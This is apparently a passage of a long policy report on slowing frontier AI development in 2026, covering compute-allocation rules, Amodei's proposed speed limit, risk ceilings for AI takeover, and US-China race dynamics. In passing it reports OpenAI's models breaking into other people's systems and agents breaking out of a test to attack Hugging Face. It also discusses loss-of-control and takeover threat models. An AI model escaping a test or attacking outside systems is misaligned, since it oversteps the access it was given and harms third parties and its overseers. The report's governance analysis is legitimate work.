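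Amodei answered in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In June he had rejected the idea that AI's problem was bad marketing, because he thinks people have good reasons to worry about AI. OpenAI answered mostly through its actions. Altman said it would put off its own share offering until it could make confident decisions about safety.

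The marketing charge is the weaker one, because scaring people is an odd way to sell a product, and abandoning a training run or shelving a finished model is expensive. The prospectus is weak evidence either way, since a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks.

Dominance is harder to dismiss. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the companies in their present order, which benefits the leader. Amodei more or less says so when he promises that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers of very large models, so small companies would be exempt at first. But an established company could pay for evaluators and reports more easily than a newcomer that had just crossed the threshold. The same slowdown would hurt the leader if every developer had to publish its methods,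 as in Plan A, because laggards would catch up, but no company offered that in 2026.

A rule can work even if its supporters have mixed motives. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering anyway. Motives matter more when companies judge their own compliance. On the day of the accord, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents. That afternoon the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other people's systems.

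## August to December 2026: Rules designed to slow developers at home first

In *AI 2040*, the United States makes a deal with China before it seriously regulates its own companies. A month after publishing that scenario, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project asked what the government could do without waiting for China. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group wrote within about a week of the employees' open letter, sets out four tentative rules for American developers, ordered from easiest to hardest to impose.

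Developers use their chips mainly for capability research (training stronger models and running the experiments that improve them), safety research, and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). The White House accord left companies free to divide their chips among these uses as they liked. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing developers, concludes that this freedom will keep the accord from slowing the race. To slow developers, a law has to limit either the compute that goes into capability research or what researchers may do with that compute.

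### A pause while the chips pile up

The easiest rule is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so auditors would only need to look for training or research of any kind. AI Futures Project thinks the government could order this with almost no preparation, but only as a stopgap. A company could prepare by generating training data in advance, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

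How much time a pause gains depends on what happens to the chips during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, two milestones that AI Futures Project uses. In AI Futures Project's example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

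If the government imposed a 12-month pause at the start of this period and the company kept buying chips, then on Gan's assumptions the company would resume with four times as many chips and do research twice as fast. The remaining work would take about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end of the period by only about five months. To delay it by a full year, the government would also have to limit research after the pause. Gan calculates that a company starting a year late could follow its original timetable with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

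### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project's next rule would let capability research continue on a small share of the chips. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.

A company with 100,000 chips might now use 50,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety research and 45,000 for customers. Gan (2026) assumes this illustrative split. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* infers from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers received at most 27–38% of its compute spending, so the true research share may be higher. Under the rule, the company would have to move 25,000 chips to customers and 20,000 to safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety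 work would advance capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips would, so capability research would effectively fall from 50,000 chips to 10,000.

Gan's model gives the resulting delay. If *x* is the share of compute in capability research, the company starts at a fraction *m* of its usual speed, and the period lasts *T* months, where

$$m = \sqrt{x/0.5}, \qquad T = 12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{2^{18/12}-1}{m}\right)$$

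| Share in capability research | Speed at the start | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full | 18 months | None |
| 25% | 71% | 22 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 45% | 28 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33 months | 15 months |

The rule would therefore cause a delay of about ten months, or fifteen if none of the safety work helped capabilities. The delay is this short despite a fivefold or tenfold cut because the company's total compute keeps growing. After 14 months, 10% of its chips would be as many as 50% were at the start. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure models' capabilities regularly and tighten the shares if progress is too fast.

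These figures depend heavily on how much research needs compute. Under the square-root assumption, research with a tenth of the compute is about three times slower. This matches Kokotajlo's rough estimate, but Davidson's figure was five times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, limiting chips is a more promising way to slow research than METR's figure suggests.

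Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares, and interviews with staff would help. The auditors would also need to confirm that customers were genuine, because a developer could pay another company to generate training data with its models and send the data back. A developer could also train on its own customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

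Safety research is harder to define, because much of it also makes models more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish their safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay for the chips and have to share the results with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

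A rule that only set a minimum amount of compute for safety research wouldn't slow AI development if the company took that compute from what it uses to serve customers. But Gan finds that in a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving customers' compute to safety, especially early on, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. That result uses risk figures from AI Futures Project's example and assumes that safety research is quite productive, though nobody has measured how productive it is.

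### Only older models may do research

Another August rule targets recursive self-improvement directly. Companies could use an AI model for capability research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. At METR's late-2026 rate, time horizons double two and a half times in nine months, so the models helping with research would have time horizons less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models.

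Compared with minimum shares, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, when AI does more of the research. It would have little effect if recursive self-improvement proved weak, so people who doubt the danger might accept it. A new model would also reach the public before its developer could use it to build the next one, which would give outsiders time to find its faults.

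Auditors would have to examine each model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted testing or monitoring, staff might describe capability work as one of those. They might also use a competitor's newer model through its public service. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a limit on research compute as about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better, because it slows development immediately. Leaving politics aside, it favours combining the two, although the August proposal had recommended choosing one.

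### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project's fourth rule would limit danger directly, while the rules above limit speed in the hope of limiting danger. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would keep a weighted average of their estimates below a ceiling, for example 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

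The ceiling would reward a company for safer designs, better monitoring or withdrawing a misbehaving model, and it would allow fast progress when the evidence of safety was strong. It would also slow development mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research, whereas a fixed share of compute causes most of its delay earlier.

The 1% figure comes from an example in which regulation reduces the risk of takeover from 75% to about 40%, with three frontier companies. If each company runs a risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total is

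$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%$$

which fits. But the rule is supposed to make the period longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, and holding the total to 40% would take an average nearer 0.6%. A monthly ceiling limits the total only if someone also limits the number of months.

The United States may not be able to delay for many more months, since AI Futures Project thinks China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep danger below a ceiling close to 1% while delaying development by no more than 12 months. Without any progress in safety, the monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling by the end of the 18-month period, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take at least 17 months with all the company's compute, at the productivity Gan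 assumes. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Nobody knows how productive it will be, so a government that promised to meet both might have to break one of its promises.

The assessments would also be the easiest part of the plan to corrupt, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. In August, AI Futures Project called this rule its best guess at the ideal, but by December it had publicly argued against starting with the rule.

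### Proving where the chips go

None of these rules would work if a company could do forbidden research on chips that auditors didn't know about. In November the group proposed a step that must come before most of them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute, and that outside auditors should verify those uses and check that no chips are missing from the report.

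Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs. Researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay, and a company could use all those improvements at once when the government let it train again. China could also steal the improvements before then. Accumulating chips pose the same problem, which is a reason to limit everyday research as well as large training runs.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports would work:

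1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data.
2. AI and human reviewers classify each job. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

In Larsen and Dean's example of a company under no restrictions, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers and only 4% to other research. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year. Gan's formula gives about seven months for the same cap, but it covers only the period after AI has automated software engineering. Larsen and Dean think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange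 something more durable, such as Plan A.

Dean and Larsen argue on their website of the same name that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, because a company can exploit either loophole without lying outright. If the error is 6% of all compute, a 15% cap would still reduce research a great deal, but a company limited to 5% could do more than twice the permitted amount. Very tight caps would need better auditing than anyone has yet proposed.

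### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei had asked for a slower pace in September and outlined a law to achieve it on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His law would have five elements:

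1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives them roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
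5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can moderate how fast capabilities advance.

The government could also block training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. In June, Amodei had asked only for power over deployment.

Of the five elements, the wait most clearly restricts speed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies to each new AI model in turn, but it is still only about four months because researchers keep using the previous model, which is almost as good. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) similarly estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI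 that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's result, each day of waiting gains about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a wait of nearly six months would gain one year, and a wait of more than eleven months would gain two. The nine-month rule from August would be about the right length for his aim.

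Anthropic's first steps are smaller still. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and may lengthen the wait later. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would gain two to four weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, while Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Research continued during those six weeks, as it would under the rules on training runs that he had warned about.

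In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland views the offer more favourably, partly because companies would get practice at waiting, but he too would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

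### A ban, a threshold or an option

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill in September. According to the magazine Reason, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. It would prohibit the same activity that Amodei proposed delaying. Legislators would have to decide where recursive self-improvement begins, since developers have used AI for years to write code and filter data.

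The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would decide that later. It calls "pacing" vague and proposes an if-then version. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks, and if a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than today. Until then, IFP offers 23 recommendations for preparing, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center, a data center that inspectors could fully verify, and work with China on guidelines and verification. It also wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead and give the government more time.

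Supporters of "radical optionality" similarly think the government should build the capacity to act on AI without slowing progress now. A slowdown would require much of that capacity, and it would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. But the government might still be preparing when it needed to act. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects policymakers to try to slow AI at some point whether or not anyone has prepared, and fears that they would then choose a badly designed rule.

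The table classifies the proposals. The delays apply to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Proposal | Estimated delay | Slowing or regulating? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute for customers | About 5 months for a year's pause, if full-speed research then resumes | Slowing regime |
| 70% customers, 25% safety | 10 to 15 months | Slowing regime |
| Research only with models nine months old | Larger the more AI speeds up research | Slowing regime |
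| Risk ceiling of 1% a month | Depends on how productive safety research is | Slowing regime, whenever the ceiling binds |
| Verified disclosures | None alone | Race-regulating rule that makes slowing possible to check |
| Amodei's assessments, tests and evaluators | None, unless the government blocks training | Race-regulating rules |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | Slowing regime, though a weak one |
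| Sanders and Casar's bill | As long as the ban lasts | Slowing regime |
| IFP's recommendations | None until a company crosses a threshold | Race-regulating rules, with slowing in reserve |
| Radical optionality | None now | No slowing, by design |

Each slowing regime here covers only developers under American law. It could end the race among them while the race with China continued.

### Who would the rules favour?

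Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic had faced a similar charge over its earlier proposals. As before, the rules on testing and evaluators would favour established companies.

Other parts of the plan are harder to explain that way. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new law. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. The wait would also most disadvantage the company with the best model for AI research. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks its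 record is mixed.

The charge of regulatory capture is more useful as a test of individual rules. A power to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk" depends on officials' judgement, so companies can lobby the officials and governments can abuse the power. Amodei recognises the problem and asks for a well-defined procedure. A cap on research compute leaves less room for favouritism, because it sets the same percentage for everyone and an auditor can measure compliance. Anyone who worries about capture should therefore prefer the cap, even though it would slow development more than Amodei's wait.

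### Would slowing American companies slow Chinese ones?

The main objection to slowing at home is that China would take the lead. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies depend on algorithms Americans discovered and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case an American model. If the best American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

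This claim is untested, and it requires Chinese progress to slow sharply just because the Americans have stopped. Under the earlier formula for a shrinking lead, *L* − *rP*, a four-month lead would last through a 12-month halt only if *r*, the speed of Chinese progress as a fraction of its usual speed, were at most one third. For an eight-month lead, the limit is two thirds. If Chinese companies need American models less than the claim assumes, a six-month lead might last only six months.

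The design of a rule also affects how much Chinese companies could copy. Under the nine-month rule, an American developer could sell a new model long before it could use that model in its own research. A Chinese company could immediately distil the model or use it for research. Amodei's wait has the same weakness on a smaller scale unless it also delays the public release. A limit on research compute avoids the problem because it delays new models for everyone.

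Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on the American lead in chips instead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI, so it could slow down somewhat and still keep pace. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

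With 3.5 times the compute, the American company could follow some of the proposed rules without falling behind in research speed, but not others. Suppose both companies start with half their compute in capability research and the Chinese company changes nothing. A 15% cap would cut the American company's research compute by a factor of 3.3, leaving the two about level. The split of 70%, 25% and 5% would cut it by a factor of at least five, making the American company's research slightly slower than its rival's. Its lead would then shrink, unless Chinese research also slowed for lack of American models to copy.

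Parrack acknowledges that the United States could lose its compute advantage if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project and the United States didn't. He also points out that racing may not preserve the lead. OpenAI's pauses and shelved model set it back weeks to months, whereas China could erase a lead overnight by stealing a model. AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead when AI surpasses humans. That seems plausible if companies use the time as Anthropic says it used its six weeks, but slowing down doesn't by itself improve security.

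If China did get close, AI Futures Project would want American companies to speed up again, which they could do quickly because they would still have their chips. But the two countries would then be almost level in the race, with more capable AI than before, and in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes the leader cut corners. The group expects slowing at home to gain about a year at most, and hopes that China will slow down too or agree to a deal within that time.

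## 2023 to 2026: Whether the United States and China are bound to race

Slowing down American companies might gain a year, but whether China would use that year to overtake them depends partly on what its leaders want from AI. Outsiders can't be sure what that is, but they can find evidence in the long instructions Chinese officials write for one another and in Chinese companies' fairly open statements of their ambitions.

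### What Chinese leaders have asked for

People who think China is racing often cite its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Official plans since then have mostly been about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan, under which AI agents and AI-equipped devices are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It sets no target for superintelligence. That October, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party urged China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

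Some evidence also suggests that China wants to lead in the technology itself. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translators render this as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", a much more modest ambition. Two years later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and methods to gain a head start.

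Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point toward superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could, but their government has mostly asked them for something else. The government's plans are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches to foreigners, because thousands of local officials spend money according to those plans, though the plans don't rule out a secret project.

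China's statements on safety are harder to judge. Xi said in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that AI must always remain under human control, and China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in a 2024 framework that AI might one day replicate itself and seek power. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance", Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi repeated the line about human control to Trump in November 2026 (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). But China gives up little by making these statements, and a country that is behind would gain from rules that held back the leader. China has not offered in any of them to limit its own training runs.

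### American statements

American officials talk more openly about winning. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes Xi's tone as more measured.

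Neither government has publicly made superintelligence a national project, but IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. The clearest evidence of a race to superintelligence therefore comes from American companies, and the evidence that Beijing has joined it is much weaker.

In *The most dangerous fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of the Chinese government racing for superintelligence, and that people in American technology and security circles have promoted the idea of such a race anyway, often to argue against regulation. "Fiction" seems right for a contest between the two governments to build superintelligence, but too strong for their competition over chips, markets and military uses of AI, which both plainly take seriously. Wu's speech is also evidence against his argument. Still,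 believing in a race could help to start one, as he and Stephen Cave warned in 2018.

### The compute gap

Chinese companies are short of chips, whatever their aims. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2, given the 7% estimate.

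At least one Chinese site is bigger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, with computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100s. That is about 11% of Colossus 2's, and Epoch AI projects that the site's capacity will more than triple by the third quarter of 2027. The developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). At full capacity, it would draw more than four times as much power as Bayin Ulanqab's computers do now.

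China has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. That ratio is a little over two to one, compared with about nine to one in Parrack's estimate for AI compute. The difference matters for any agreement because a country that already had the buildings and power could quickly use a new supply of chips.

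The supply from Chinese factories will probably stay small for some years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy, and export controls have made it scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be

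$$\frac{1}{11 \times 9} \approx 1\%$$

of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory and still reach only about 11%. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, although its chips will improve substantially.

Smuggling finished chips is a more direct way around the controls. The American think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all as powerful as an H100, they would provide more compute than Horinger has. That is a lot for a secret project, but little compared with what the United States could sell legally. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than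 it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Training on Chinese chips has also been difficult. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed one of DeepSeek's models. But Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the controls are slowing Chinese developers but no longer stopping them from training large models at home.

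The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. That was somewhat early, since AI Futures Project still put the American lead at four to eight months in August 2026. At METR's late-2026 growth rate, a model six months behind has a time horizon about a third as long as the leader's. Chinese companies have come this close with a ninth of the compute, which suggests that they are very efficient, very good at copying, or both. If they are close mainly because they copy, they may find it much harder to take the lead than to follow.

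Chinese researchers don't seem to expect to take the lead soon. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

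### Who would accept a tie?

Some people conclude from this gap that the leading country is far enough ahead to slow down. Others conclude that the country behind has a reason to accept a deal, and Plan A relies on this. Both can be true, but a wide gap also gives the leader less reason to sign.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a safe tie is worth 0.6 to each side. Racing ends in disaster, also worth 0, with probability *d*. If the leader's chance of coming first is *w*, racing is worth *w*(1 − *d*) to it, so it prefers the tie once

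$$d > 1 - \frac{0.6}{w}$$

| Leader's chance of coming first | Leader prefers a tie if the risk of disaster is above | Most that racing can be worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 33% | 0.10 |

The follower accepts a tie in every row. The leader readily accepts one in a close race, but with a 90% chance of winning it would have to believe that racing was very dangerous. In September, Trump said he saw little reason to do much with Beijing because the United States was leading, which fits the last row.

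The follower would be eager for an agreement only if it produced a real tie. China would have little reason to sign one that froze both countries at their current level, because that would leave it permanently behind. It might also prefer to wait if it expects the gap to close. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 because its leaders thought a building race would leave them even further behind. Chinese leaders who looked at the growth of Bayin Ulanqab might conclude that an AI race would narrow the gap, although Epoch AI's figures for memory suggest that this would take a long time.

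### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the best reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Someone who wants the United States to race presumably believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that countries act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman find three dangers in those beliefs:

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its independence has good reason to attack before the other side finishes.
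2. **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army might also defeat its makers' attempts to control it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
3. **The end of democracy.** Whoever commanded such an AI would have the same advantage over the country's own courts and legislature.

All three get worse as the prize gets bigger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, argues that the war might start in the Taiwan Strait, because racing would make a crisis there more likely to escalate.

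Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" (another name for the stag hunt) and that cooperation is achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how this could work. Racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Suppose that any race carries a 15% risk of war and an independent 15% risk of losing control, and that either would reduce the payoff to zero. The chance of avoiding both is 0.85², or about 72%, so the expected payoff from racing alone falls to about 2.9. If one country holds back, the other now does better by holding back too, even without counting the danger to democracy.

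The best reply is that escaping the prisoner's dilemma may not help much. With those risks, holding back while a rival races is worth 0, and joining the race is worth about 1.4. A country would have to be about 93% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the risks were 30% each, it would need to be only about 49% confident. Two governments could accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and still race because they thought the dangers were moderate and didn't trust each other. Inspections would help them trust each other, and better evidence about loss of control might change their view of the dangers.

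Governments can also avoid the trap if they expect AI to bring a useful military and economic advantage but not a decisive one. They then have a reason to compete and little reason to fear that a rival would go to war over it. Most official statements in both countries seem to reflect this view. The argument against racing applies most strongly to someone like Aschenbrenner, who believes the advantage would be decisive. It gives other governments no reason to stop until they share his view, and by then the race may be nearly over.

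### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese raised American restrictions, and they announced no agreement. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on the use of AI that the two leaders had publicly agreed on, but it included no way to check compliance, and there is no sign that either of them had wanted to give up that control. It also did not address the speed of AI development.

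AI came up again in trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit. The seventh is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese and American texts, which are nearly identical and differ mainly in that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" while the Chinese government calls it AI. Readers could easily mistake the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for talks about whether to build superintelligence.

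The channel could still prevent a war. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the US government was responsible unless they were warned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But two days before Trump and Xi met in November, the two governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

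Bessent had explained on 10 November what Washington wanted from the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warns against illusions about their differences. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is mainly Bessent's account. The Chinese report by Xiong mentions human control of AI in general but not military operations.

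At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the published agreements limits compute, training or research, or lets either country inspect the other's data centers, so at most they regulate the race. But they give officials from both countries a reason to keep meeting, which the MIRI researchers had suggested as a first step.

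### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

IFP wants tighter controls partly because they would give the United States both time and leverage over China. There is some precedent for easing controls in exchange for concessions. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described renewed sales of Nvidia chips as necessary to restart Chinese shipments of vital materials. The United States might also be able to trade chip sales for inspections.

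But the United States can use this leverage only by giving some of it up. CFR's estimate for three million H200s shows how much a generous offer could reduce the American lead. The leverage may also be shrinking, because an offer of chips is worth less if China doesn't want to buy them. The H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, but Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply.

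Controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would find chips most easily if a few companies had made them all and kept sales records. Chinese factories outside that supply chain would need separate inspections. Anyone who owns smuggled chips has a strong reason not to declare them, so a deal would probably have to include an amnesty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government already has too little information to know how China is using compute, and recommends requiring sellers to identify their customers, which would be useful with or without a deal.

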